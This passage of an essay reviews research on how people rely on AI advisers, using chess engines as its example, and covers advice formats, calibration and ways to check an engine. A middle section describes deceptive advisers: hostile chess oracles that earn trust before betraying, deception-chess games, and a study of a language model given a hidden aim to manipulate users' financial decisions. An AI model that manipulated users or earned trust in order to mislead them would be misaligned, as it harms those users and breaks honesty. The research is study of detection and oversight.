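The club player knows that her engine is superhuman, and this may affect how much she relies on it. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) studied the effect of telling players that their opponent in StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, was superhuman. Most of its statistics come not from people but from personas, fictional players whose reactions were generated by Google's language model Gemini. When the personas learned that the AI was superhuman, their average trust rose from 2.45 to 4.50 out of 5 among the less skilled and from 1.70 to 4.35 among the experts.

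The researchers also ran the experiment with 32 people across three skill levels and three conditions, an average of fewer than four per group. Novices who faced a superhuman AI gave it a trust score of 4.80 if they knew what it was and 3.50 if they didn't. Experts gave it 4.60 and 3.25. Intermediate players trusted it less when they knew what it was, giving it 3.00 compared with 3.75.

Simulated players rated the AI much fairer when they knew it was superhuman, but people at all three levels who knew this rated it less fair than those who faced the same AI without knowing. The large, statistically significant effects among simulated players are therefore not good evidence about people. The human results at most hint that disclosure can raise trust. They also concern trust in an opponent, which partly meant being willing to play it again and so differs from being willing to follow its advice.

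### Reliance when the cases change

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested reliance outside the domain more directly, by keeping the adviser the same and changing the cases. Their study, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, used three tasks, with 1,296 online workers for each. In one task, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For both, the AI had learned only from defendants aged about 25 or over, and the new defendants were younger. In the third task, people guessed a person's profession from a biography. The AI had learned from longer biographies, and the new ones were short.

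Each worker judged ten familiar cases and ten new ones. The table shows the accuracy of the AI and of people who worked without it.

| Task | AI, familiar cases | AI, new cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

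On familiar cases, people with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks, so they would have been more accurate if they had followed it more. On new cases, they came closer to the AI's accuracy, mainly in the two tasks about defendants, but never did significantly better. The AI's accuracy was a low standard in those two tasks, where guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

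For defendants, people agreed with the AI less often on the new cases, including those where it was wrong, as calibrated users should. For biographies, they agreed with it more often on the new cases, although it was less accurate there. They overruled it most on the longer biographies, where it was about 20 points better than people working alone. In a small pilot study, participants felt more confident about biographies than about defendants, so they may have trusted their own reading too much.

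Agreement is only a rough measure of reliance, because a person can reach the AI's answer without help. In the first task, agreement would still have fallen from about 54% on familiar cases to 51% on new ones if people had ignored the AI and their errors had been independent of the AI's. Lower accuracy by both people and the AI may therefore explain some of the apparent caution about the AI's advice on younger defendants.

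*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports a more dangerous pattern from another experiment, Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!*, in which people relied on an AI more outside its training distribution, where it performed worse. Together, the two experiments give no reason to expect that people will reliably become more cautious when an adviser leaves its domain.

### From one success to the next

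To adjust their reliance, users have to use the cases they have seen to predict how the adviser will do on the next one. People have long practice at making such predictions about each other, and can assume that someone who solves a difficult equation can almost certainly do simple arithmetic. Such inferences can fail with machines, as KataGo's weakness shows.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa and colleagues showed participants one answer and asked them to predict whether whoever had given it would also answer another question correctly. Participants' confidence was a fairly good guide to whether the second answer was correct when the answers came from people, but less clearly so when they came from language models. The comparison used a narrow set of questions and 300 answers from 15 people, so the result may not hold for other topics or newer models.

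*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people's trust in a model can be affected by both its stated accuracy on test data and the accuracy they observe in use. But the stated figure, like an engine's average error rate, applies only to cases similar to those tested.

Without either kind of information, people can still notice how often the adviser agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied this situation and found that agreement affects how much people rely on a model. How much they can learn from it depends on their own accuracy. For questions with two possible answers and independent errors, an adviser of accuracy p agrees with a user of accuracy q at the rate

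A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the user is right 95% of the time, a perfect adviser agrees with her in 95% of cases and an adviser that is always wrong agrees in 5%, so she can soon tell them apart. If she is right 60% of the time, the rates are 60% and 40%, and she would need many cases to tell them apart. If she is right half the time, every adviser agrees with her half the time, so she can't judge an adviser by how often it agrees with her.

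Jones and colleagues created this last situation on purpose. On the first four questions, each student had been right twice and wrong twice, and every adviser agreed with the student twice. This may be why students without feedback learned so little, while some earlier experiments had found that people can judge an adviser without being told the answers. Outside the lab, agreement can even mislead. If the club player and the engine both overrate the extra material in a fortress, their agreement will raise her trust in the engine in a position where the engine is wrong.

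### How one habit can cause both errors

The same behaviour can make a person rely too little on an adviser inside its domain and too much outside it. Suppose the club player follows the engine in half of their disagreements, whatever the position. With the accuracies used before (98% for the engine inside its domain, 40% outside it, and 60% for her), she is right 79% of the time inside the domain, 19 percentage points less than if she always followed the engine. Outside it, she is right 50% of the time, 10 points less than if she always trusted herself.

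A user who relies on her own confidence to decide when to follow the engine may do even worse. In a familiar position, the club player has a favourite move and good reasons for it, so she overrules the engine where it is most reliable. In a strange position, she has no strong opinion and follows the engine. Suppose she follows it in 40% of disagreements inside its domain and 70% outside. She would be right about 75% of the time inside and 46% outside. If her positions are split evenly between the two, her overall accuracy is just under 61%, compared with 60% if she had no engine and 69% if she always followed it.

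This explanation fits Chiang and Yin's finding, but not the results for defendants in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where people agreed with the AI less on unfamiliar cases. It also combines evidence from very different situations. The chess players and radiologists had their own expertise and received answers without arguments, while most of Jones's participants were students who heard a persuasive case about questions they found difficult. These differences, rather than the limits of the adviser's domain, must explain some of the contrast between too little and too much reliance.

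A better test would give the same players the same engine's advice on ordinary and blocked positions, and ask how confident they were before they saw the advice. It could also vary which positions the players received feedback on. In Jones's experiments, feedback taught people whether an adviser was generally reliable, but it could not teach them which questions the adviser was reliable on. If the club player gets feedback only on ordinary positions, she may learn to trust the engine more in blocked ones too, like the students who gave up a correct answer because the adviser had been right four times before.

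## When the adviser's aims are also in doubt

The adviser that argued students out of a correct answer, after being right four times, did so because the researchers had told it which answer to defend. So far, the club player has doubted only her engine's competence. It may make errors or recommend a move that suits an engine better than it suits her, but she has had no reason to think anyone built it to make her lose.

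A scheme from research on organisations divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) used it in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* to ask people about AI assistants. A chess rating measures only ability, and the engine's strength makes its benevolence and integrity harder to judge. If the club player can't find the engine's good moves herself, she probably can't find the flaw in a bad move that it picked because it looks good.

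### An oracle that may be hostile

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying this problem with chess programs. It calls the adviser an oracle, meaning a system that can affect the world only through the messages it sends. At the start of a game, the player randomly receives either a friendly oracle, trained to make her win, or a hostile one, trained to make her lose. Both are far stronger than she is. She knows the probability of each but not which one she has.

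Training would involve four programs: the two oracles, a player that receives the advice, and an opponent. They would learn by playing a huge number of games, as AlphaZero did. Before each of the player's turns, the oracle could suggest one move, several moves, or moves with reasons. The opponent would train separately so that it doesn't learn to expect an oracle. The researchers would adjust the opponent's computing power until it was as strong as the player without advice. Humans could take over the player's role later.

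The experiment would mainly measure the probability of friendliness below which the player ignores the oracle. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to a recommended one, so that the experimenters could detect when the advice was ignored. A threshold of 40% would worry Miller and colleagues more than one of 20%.

An invented example shows what such a threshold measures. Suppose the club player wins half her games alone, 95% if she always follows a friendly oracle and 20% if she always follows a hostile one, with no draws. If r is the probability that the oracle is friendly, following it blindly is better than ignoring it when

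0.95r + 0.20(1 − r) > 0.50

which means r above 40%. If she could tell some of the good advice from the bad, it would be worth listening at a lower r, so the distance below 40% would show how much her judgement adds.

Miller and colleagues chose chess because it already has superhuman programs, and because they suspect that the methods used to train those programs could also produce oracles. They hope practice with narrow oracles will help people deal with a future system that is superhuman at nearly everything. For instance, if players did best by following only advice they understood, that would suggest that comprehensibility matters for such a system too. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

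### What one suspicious move reveals

Suppose the club player thinks her adviser is 80% likely to be honest, and it recommends a move that looks bad to her. How far her trust should fall depends on three quantities:

- b, the share of a hostile adviser's recommendations that are bad
- s, the chance that a bad move looks bad to her
- f, the chance that a good move looks bad to her

If an honest adviser recommends only good moves, a suspicious recommendation multiplies the odds that the adviser is hostile by

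(b·s + (1 − b)·f) / f = 1 + b(s/f − 1)

The table compares her with a grandmaster, using invented numbers and b = 20%.

| | Grandmaster | Club player |
|---|---|---|
| Bad moves that look bad (s) | 80% | 15% |
| Good moves that look bad (f) | 5% | 10% |
| Odds of hostility multiplied by | 4 | 1.1 |
| Chance of honesty after one suspicious move | 50% | 78% |
| Recommendations a hostile adviser makes, on average, before the odds are even | about 10 | about 2,600 |

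The grandmaster would detect a hostile adviser within a game, whereas the club player might need more than sixty games if she judged only by how the moves look. A stronger adviser is even harder for her to detect, because it can choose bad moves whose refutations lie deeper, which lowers s, and because its honest recommendations look stranger, which raises f. Once s equals f, a suspicious move gives her no evidence about whether the adviser is hostile.

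Miller and colleagues describe the same difficulty from the adviser's side. A hostile oracle has to find moves that look good but fail later, and what looks good depends on how people see chess, which a program can't learn from the rules alone. A friendly oracle may have to pass over the strongest move for a good one that also looks good to the player. It can't prove its good intentions by declaring them, because a hostile oracle could send the same message.

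Results are easier to judge than moves, but they come too late to save the game. With the winning chances above, she is 16 times as likely to lose if she follows every recommendation from a hostile adviser as from a friendly one (80% against 5%). A single loss therefore lowers the probability that the adviser is honest from 80% to 20%.

### When good advice is evidence of good aims

A record of good results is evidence of good aims only if a hostile adviser would have been unwilling to produce it. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player opens two of many doors, one at a time, and an oracle recommends each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. If the first recommendation leads to the great prize, the player can trust the second, because a hostile oracle would never give away the great prize to withhold the small one.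 Economists call this a separating equilibrium because benevolent and hostile oracles behave differently, so the player can tell them apart.

A second version of the game adds a trap behind one of the doors. The trap does far more harm than the great prize does good, but only if the player opens that door second. A hostile oracle will therefore let the player have the prize to gain her trust. It will copy whatever a friendly oracle does to earn trust, so the player learns nothing from the first door, a result called a pooling equilibrium. Chess is closer to this second version, because an adviser can help a player win a pawn at move 10 and still make her lose the game at move 30.

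It can make sense to follow an adviser that is probably hostile. If one of ten doors hides a prize and the others hide nothing, guessing succeeds 10% of the time, so advice is worth following whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly is above 10%. A chess player in a hopeless position also has little to lose by following advice. Miller and colleagues would exclude such positions from their measurements because following advice there takes no judgement.

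### Two games of deception chess

In 2023 Yudkowsky suggested a simpler experiment with human advisers, in which a weak player gets advice from three stronger ones, two of whom are lying. Members of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss reasoning and AI, tried it. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports the first game. The player, Alex, had a strength of roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers were around 1500 to 1600. The opponent was the program Komodo on a weak setting, which Zane put at 1200 to 1300. Zane was the honest adviser, and Aphyer and Adam were the deceivers. All four discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

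Alex won but guessed wrong about the advisers, giving Aphyer a 70% chance of being the honest one. Alex had focused on comparing the recommended moves rather than testing the advisers, avoided risky positions, and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. Alex recognised many of the recommended moves as good but would not have thought of them.

The clues to who was lying were poor. Alex noted who had suggested a pawn advance that turned out badly, and Adam kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was bad. Adam also suspected that an early bishop move had given him away, though an engine rates it about as good as the move Alex played. Zane aroused suspicion by honestly suggesting that Alex give up a pawn for a won endgame. Chris Land, a writer who commented on the experiment, thinks almost any human advice will look deceptive against a reasonably strong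 opponent.

Aphyer, the deceptive adviser, had planned to build trust with honest advice and betray Alex later, but Komodo's position collapsed too soon. At move 21, Zane favoured a queen move, and Aphyer invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. The danger was real, so Aphyer's main contribution was to save Alex from a serious mistake.

Max, who was new to chess, lost the second game, which he played against a weaker setting of Komodo. He had one honest and two deceptive advisers, all rated around 1900 on Chess.com. Short of time, he captured a rook on the advice of one of the deceivers, though the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, and he lost his queen on the next move. But Max judged his advisers better than Alex had. Afterwards he said he was sure that the adviser who recommended the capture had been lying, and when he learned that there had been two deceivers,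 he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

Zane never organised a third game, and one win in two is statistically compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The same players didn't play comparison games without advisers, or with only honest ones, so it isn't clear whether the advice helped Alex or hurt Max. The players also differed in strength, and Max misread the notation at least once. The games do show that picking good moves and identifying the honest adviser are different tasks, since each player managed only one of them.

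### Questioning two advisers about one position

In *AI debate* (2023), Richard Willis posted two positions on the same forum and, for each, wrote the arguments of two imaginary AIs, one truthful and one deceptive. Readers could only read the first debate, and three who answered chose the deceptive AI's move. The moves were close in strength, so this was not a serious error. But one of the three had at first agreed with the truthful AI, then turned against it because its main line was too long to check and left out a move the reader thought was strong. This reader could not rule out hidden traps beyond about three moves.

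In the second debate, a reader could question both AIs. After a long exchange, the reader was 75% confident in the deceptive one and played its move, which turned a two-pawn advantage into a two-pawn deficit. Most of the reader's questions had been about a knight move, but the refutation was a pawn capture that the deceptive AI had dismissed at the start. The reader concluded that catching the mistake would have taken at least two more questions to the truthful AI. Cross-examination can expose a false claim only if the user asks about the right line, which a weak player often can't identify.

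### Language models with assigned aims

Later experiments used real AI advisers, though not in chess. The students in the experiments of Jones and colleagues couldn't tell whether an adviser was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead, but the comparison with human advisers suggests that people may be least convincing when they defend something false that they don't believe. On the last question, human advisers who had to argue against their own first answer succeeded 74% of the time when defending the truth and 26% when defending a falsehood. For those who argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. The language model succeeded 78% of the time with the truth and 63% with a falsehood, so listeners had fewer clues to whether it was right, though this difference between human and machine advisers could be due to chance.

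Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask a language model for advice on everyday topics, such as managing money. The model had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering them towards high-risk decisions. From the third reply on, about half of the participants saw labels that pointed out manipulative passages and the aim behind them. The beliefs of those who saw labels moved 78% less towards the model's aim than the beliefs of those who didn't.

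These labels came from the model's own plan for each reply, which an ordinary user can't see. Two of the researchers also separately labelled 100 replies from the text alone. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model doing the same task scored at most 0.11 against them. Naming a particular tactic is harder than sensing that an adviser is pushing, and participants in a pilot study often noticed without help that an earlier, cruder version of the model was pushing them. Still, if researchers who know that a model is manipulative can't reliably agree on where it is doing so, an ordinary user has little chance of working out its aims from a few replies.

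### Whether chess is a fair test

Critics of the LessWrong games objected that chess is too easy to check. Given enough time, the advisers could play complete games against each other from the position on the board, and the player could copy the winner's first move. A deceiver could win these games only by playing well, so the player would get a good move whoever won. Zane replied that the rules should forbid this, because people often can't test a real plan before committing to it. But there is no clear line between playing out a game and explaining which reply refutes a capture. One suggestion was to limit each adviser to one recommendation and one answer to a follow-up question. The objection is a good reason not to generalise from chess to other kinds of advice, but it is reassuring for club players, who can check a suspicious move with a second engine.

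Real advisers also rarely want their users to fail completely. An adviser with something to sell, like a drug company reporting on its own drug, gives mostly sound advice that is biased on a few points. Miller and colleagues allow for this and suggest testing oracles whose aims only partly conflict with the player's, such as one trained only to get the opponent's queen captured at some point in the game.

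Partial conflict makes bad aims harder to detect. If only 2% of the adviser's recommendations are bad, instead of 20%, a suspicious move multiplies the odds that the adviser is hostile by 1.3 for the grandmaster and by 1.01 for the club player. Fewer bad recommendations will usually do less harm, but not if they come at the moments that matter most. In Keren's simulations, one well-timed strong move greatly helped the weaker player, and one well-timed bad move could presumably do comparable damage.

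The LessWrong games may also have been too easy for the players, because the deceivers were amateurs with little practice at lying about chess. Aphyer thinks social deception may be among the last skills at which AI becomes superhuman, in which case experiments with human deceivers would stay relevant for some time. Miller and colleagues accept that practice with chess oracles would not prepare anyone for a system that could talk people into acting against their own interests.

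## Ways of giving advice that keep reliance within bounds

The advisers in these experiments, honest or not, recommended particular moves, as engines normally do. An engine could instead warn the player that a moment is critical, narrow her choice to a few good moves, or wait to show its move until she has chosen her own. The form of the advice affects how much she relies on it and how well she plays afterwards.

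| Form of advice | What the player sees | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The best move | Decide whether to play it, then follow it up |
| Warning | A sign that the moment is critical | Find the move |
| Narrowed choice | A few good moves, with the rest blocked | Choose one of them |
| Confidence display | The move and the chance that it is right | Compare that chance with her own |
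| Explanation | The move and the reasons for it | Judge the reasons |
| Delayed answer | Nothing until she has chosen a move | Decide whether to change her mind |

### Warnings and supplied moves

*Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared recommendations with warnings. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games. In some games, a program showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it alerted them to such moments but showed no move. In the rest, they had no help.

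At the critical moment, players did best when they were shown the move, but a warning also helped. On the moves that followed, players who had been shown a move made more mistakes and took longer, while those who had only been warned played better. Over the whole experiment, both kinds of help were better than none.

The researchers think a supplied move replaces the player's own thinking. Finding a good move usually involves working out what comes next, so a player who is given the move and plays it at once can be unprepared for the next position. One participant quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

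Laziness may not be the whole explanation. The best move can also lead to a position that the player can't handle, as the pawn push does for the club player. In Keren's simulations, giving a weaker program one strong move at a random moment didn't help it, and a program can't get lazy. Researchers could test this by comparing players who were shown a move with equally strong players who found the same move after a warning, since both would then face the same position.

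Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a supplied move from the warning alone, and weaker players got less. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability u without help and w after a warning, and always plays it when she sees it. The warning then gives her a share

(w − u) / (1 − u)

of the immediate benefit. In an invented example, a warning raises a strong player's chance from 50% to 85%, which is 70% of the possible gain, and a beginner's from 10% to 28%, which is 20%. The strong player could have found the move and only needed to know that it was worth looking for. The beginner knows that something is there but still can't find it.

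A warning also does less harm than a recommended move when the engine is wrong. If the engine overrates a drawn fortress, a player who copies its move may throw away a win, whereas a player who gets a false warning loses only some thinking time. But a warning only helps someone who has time to think. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of pilots about to collide, who need to be told what to do.

### Help on demand

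Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani also studied how supplied moves affect learning, in a 12-week trial with more than 200 chess-club students. According to Poulidis's project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all the students played against an engine set to their own level and received warnings at critical moments. After the student moved, the program either confirmed that the move was best or revealed the one the student had missed, with an explanation. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

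Students with the button improved their performance by 30% and those without it by 64%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Students with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and about 11 times by the last week, although they knew they were relying on it too much. Strong players and beginners both overused it. The most motivated students lost less than others, but they too would have learned more without the button. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained when the researchers retested the students weeks later.

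The students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made the training less rewarding. If learning were proportional to the number of games, this alone would reduce a 64% gain to about 49%. That would explain less than half of the gap. The rest presumably comes from what the students did during the games. Pressing the button did the most harm in positions that were hard for the student but within reach, and little harm in trivial positions or ones far beyond the student's ability.

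This result gives some support to Lange's concern that experts would lose skills they already had, although these students failed to gain a skill in the first place. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints per session. The trial tested neither, since it compared only students with and without the button.

### A narrowed choice of moves

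A player can ignore a recommendation or a warning. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, designed a system that she can't ignore, because it blocks every action that an AI rates too far below the best one. The system first rescales the AI's ratings so that the worst available action gets 0 and the best gets 1. If v(a) is the rescaled rating of action a, the person may choose the best action or any other for which

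v(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

where W is a small random boost and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much choice the person has. At ε = 1 every action is available, and at ε = 0 there is practically only the AI's favourite.

Suppose the club player has five moves with expected scores of 0.51 (the pawn push), 0.50 (the rook exchange), 0.47, 0.30 and 0.01. Their rescaled ratings are 1, 0.98, 0.92, 0.58 and 0. With ε = 0.1 and no boost, she may choose among the first three. She can still exchange rooks for reasons the engine's scores don't reflect, but she can't choose either of the two much weaker moves.

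The designers have to find the best ε by experiment, because it depends on how well people choose from the sets. The random boost makes average results change smoothly with ε, so results at one setting also help predict results at nearby settings. The designers split the range from 0 to 1 in half and have people play games at the midpoint of each half. They drop any interval whose results are too far below the best, halve the rest, and repeat with more games per setting.

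In the main test, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a firefighting game. They chose one burning square at a time to put out on a map of 100 forest squares, while the fire spread partly at random. The AI alone did much better than people alone. At the best setting, people using the system did 29.65% better than people without it and 2.31% better than the AI alone, on a measure that counts the squares lost to fire. In most experiments where the AI is the stronger partner, the team does worse than the AI alone, so even a small gain is notable. The participants didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, because the system limited how far they could depart from its advice.

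The 2.31% may be slightly too high, because the researchers compared dozens of settings and reported the best. A toy firefighting game is also very different from chess, and nobody seems to have tested the method on chess players.

Limiting the player to a set of moves could help with one kind of engine error. When an engine rates a drawn fortress at +3.00 and a winning line at +2.00, both numbers correspond to an expected score of about 1.00 on Stockfish's curve, so a set based on expected scores would include both moves. The player would still have to recognise the fortress. If the rules have changed, the system may block the best move, and she can't overrule it. Most chess programs can display several of the best moves, so she can treat those with nearly the same expected score as equally good, which has a similar effect without blocking any moves.

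### Confidence displays

Many systems recommend a single answer but add something to help the user judge it. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six such aids. They asked 108 people 20 questions each about meals for managing diabetes. Participants answered each question first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally with one of the six aids.

Participants' accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5% with the AI's advice, but they would have reached 77.5% by always copying the AI. They were no better at accepting good advice than at rejecting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, participants who had been right at first switched to a wrong answer in 46% of cases. When the AI was right, participants who had been wrong at first switched to the right answer in 42% of cases.

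The clearest improvement came from showing participants the AI's confidence beside their own. Asking them to state their confidence, or asking them questions about the AI's answer, had no significant effect on accuracy. But with only 18 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Everyone also used the aid on their third attempt at a question, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again.

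A confidence display may also lead people to think less. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that fact-checkers put in less effort when an AI was confident. This saves time if the confidence is justified, but if an engine is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar position, the display discourages the thinking that might have led the player to notice the error.

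A fixed on-screen display of a system's reliability may have no effect. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which people kept relying too much on a system even though they could always see an indicator of its reliability. An extra signal that drew their attention solved the problem.

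Fukuchi and Yamada therefore built a system that shows the AI's confidence only when this is likely to help. For each task, it predicts the probability r that the user will leave the task to the AI, both with and without seeing the AI's confidence. It compares both predictions with p, the AI's estimated chance of success, and shows the confidence if that would bring r sufficiently closer to p. Suppose an engine has an estimated 10% chance of being right about a blocked position. If the system predicts an 80% chance that the player will follow the engine without seeing its confidence and a 30% chance after seeing it, showing the confidence would reduce the gap between r and p from 70 percentage points to 20, so the system shows it.

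In the test, 52 people looked at 60 distorted images of letters and digits and decided each time whether to read them or leave them to an AI. Their decisions stayed about as good when the system left out displays it classed as unnecessary, but got worse in a comparison group where it left out displays at random. The system relied on the AI's own confidence, so it could not have corrected an AI that was confident about images it misread.

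### Explanations

Explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice as well as right advice. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) cites two examples. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not consistently improve the results of human-AI teams and could make people more likely to follow incorrect recommendations. Bussone and colleagues studied medical decisions and found that fuller explanations increased trust but could also lead to overreliance. Chen and colleagues do little to settle the matter because they attribute better decisions to written explanations in their summary but to visual ones in their detailed results.

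Whether a persuasive explanation helps depends on how often the adviser is right. Let ΔH be the increase in how often the user accepts right advice when she is wrong, and ΔF the increase in how often she accepts wrong advice when she is right. If errors are independent, her accuracy changes by

p(1 − q)ΔH − q(1 − p)ΔF

where p and q are the adviser's accuracy and her own. Suppose an explanation raises both rates by 20 percentage points. With the club player's accuracy of 60%, it adds 7.6 points where the engine is right 98% of the time and takes away 4 points where the engine is right 40% of the time. An experiment that tests only familiar cases will therefore make such an explanation look good.

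An explanation is more useful if the player can check it herself. An engine's line that ends in checkmate or wins a piece shows her why the move is good. If the line ends in a quiet position evaluated at +0.8, she still has to trust the engine's evaluation of that position.

### Feedback and deciding first

In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, people relied much less on a misleading adviser if they learned the right answer after each question. Feedback can also improve players' own decisions, depending on which ones they review. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on a large online chess platform. Players later did better after AI feedback on failures and worse after feedback on successes, but they were far more likely to ask for it after successes. Because the players chose what to review, this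 is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

Feedback teaches a player more about her own judgement if she has first committed to an answer. The students in the 12-week trial had to do this unless they pressed the button. Committing first also keeps the engine's move from influencing her before she has looked at the position.

However, a player who commits to her own answer before seeing the advice may become stubborn. The players in Bouacida's experiment gave their own evaluations first, then kept about half of them when a much stronger player disagreed. Chen's participants also answered first, but still gave up nearly half of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Neither experiment included a group who saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell from them how much the order matters. A player who wants to learn has good reason to decide first, but if she only wants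 the best move in an ordinary position, deciding first may make her less likely to play it.

### Checks that a weaker player can run

People can check an engine's advice without distrusting it. Pyae surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found practically no correlation between how much they trusted the answers and how often they said they double-checked them (r = 0.01). About two thirds agreed that they check before acting. These are self-reports, but they suggest that checking can be routine at any level of trust.

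The easiest check is to ask the engine the same question in another form, as Fluri and colleagues did. The player can enter the position with the colours swapped, or play the recommended move, and see whether the evaluation stays consistent.

She can also let the engine play both sides of the position. If an evaluation of +3.00 is right, it should rise towards a forced win as the game continues. If it is still +3.00 after 30 moves and neither side has made progress, she has probably found a fortress. At one second per half-move, this takes a minute.

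Playing out games is an impractical way to detect a difference as small as the one between the pawn push and the rook exchange. She would need roughly 300 games from each position to distinguish such a difference from chance, which would take 20 hours in total at two minutes per game.

A player can find out whether she could follow up the engine's move only by playing the position herself. She can start just after the move, without having seen the rest of the line, and play against a program set to her own level. One game is weak evidence, but if she soon goes wrong, she learns which later move she needs to study.

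### When two engines share errors

A second engine that repeats the first one's errors adds no more evidence than the followers of Goldman's guru do. Suppose the club player thinks Stockfish's choice between two moves in a strange position is 69% likely to be right. The table shows how a second engine should change her estimate, using invented agreement rates for two engines. Both agree with 90% of Stockfish's right choices, but one also agrees with 45% of its wrong choices and the other with 80%.

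| Agreement with Stockfish's wrong choices | Chance that Stockfish is right if the second engine agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 82% | 29% |
| 80% | 71% | 53% |

With the first engine, a disagreement is a good reason to prefer the other move. With the second, she learns little from agreement, and a disagreement gives her little basis for choosing between the moves.

Stockfish and Leela are most likely to differ in their search errors, so one may find a sacrifice that the other misses. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied a related error inside a chess-playing network. In some puzzles, the network ranks the correct move first partway through its calculation, but other learned preferences lower the move's rank by the final stage. An engine with different preferences, or one that relies more on search, might still choose that move.

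Stockfish and Leela are more likely to share errors of evaluation, because Stockfish may have learned from Leela's scores to overrate the same fortresses. A newer version of the same engine is probably even less independent. A tablebase is a far better second opinion than either program, but only when few enough pieces are left on the board.

Some errors affect every engine. If the player has entered the position wrongly, or she and her friend have changed the rules, all ordinary engines will analyse the wrong game. They will also all assume that both sides play as well as an engine. To find out what players at her level tend to do, she can consult Maia instead.

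### A protocol for one player

Suppose the club player has just lost a game and wants to know what to play the next time she reaches a similar position. She can use the following steps. The times are rough estimates, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Her time | What she does with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She checks that the engine has the right rules and is answering her question | 10 seconds per game | If not, she decides alone |
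| 2. The engine marks the moves that cost her at least 0.05 in expected score, but hides the better moves | None (about 4 minutes for the engine) | She goes to the marked positions |
| 3. She looks for a better move and writes it down with the reply she expects | 3 minutes per position | She then reveals the engine's moves |
| 4. She looks at all moves within 0.05 of the best | 10 seconds | If hers is among them, she keeps it |
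| 5. Otherwise, she plays through the engine's main line | 1 minute | If it ends in checkmate or a clear gain of material, she follows the engine |
| 6. If the line ends quietly, she runs a longer search, swaps the colours and consults a second engine | 4 minutes | If the results conflict, she keeps her own move for now |
| 7. If they agree, she plays on from the engine's move against a program at her level | 10 minutes | If she copes, she adopts the move; if not, she keeps her own and studies where she went wrong |

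The limit of 0.05 allows for the small inconsistencies that Fluri and colleagues found in engine evaluations. A smaller limit would send her to many positions where the engine's preference may be an accident of the search. She can raise the limit if she has less time. She can also skip the three minutes of thought when a position is far too hard for her, since the students in the 12-week trial lost little by looking up the answer in such cases.

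If the engine marks five positions in a 40-move game, she might solve two herself, understand two more from the engine's line, and take one through the last two steps. She would need a little over half an hour, and would spend nearly half of it looking for her own moves.

Step 2 can't reveal an error that the engine also makes, so she should add any blocked position, and any in which the engine gave one side a large advantage that never grew, and spend a minute letting the engine play both sides.

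The engine would not mark her rook exchange at move 23, because it lowers her evaluation by only about 0.01. She can keep playing it in similar positions and use the time to study the moves that lost her the game.

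## General assistants, whose domain has no clear edge

The club player may still want to know why the engine rates the pawn push highest. The engine shows only a number and a line of moves, so she asks a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which explains the idea behind the push in three clear paragraphs. When she then asks whether she should leave her job to teach chess, it answers just as clearly and at the same length.

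She could not have asked the engine about her job, because it accepts only chess positions. An assistant accepts almost any question, and its answer about her career looks as well informed as its answer about the pawn push. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this versatility can give users the illusion that an assistant is competent at everything, and that users can mistake polished writing for reliable content. They add that overreliance is harder to detect in personal decisions, which often have no agreed right answer.

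The club player needed two accuracy figures for the engine, one inside its domain and one outside. An assistant may have a different accuracy for every kind of question, even when the questions are about the same chess move.

### Language models as chess players

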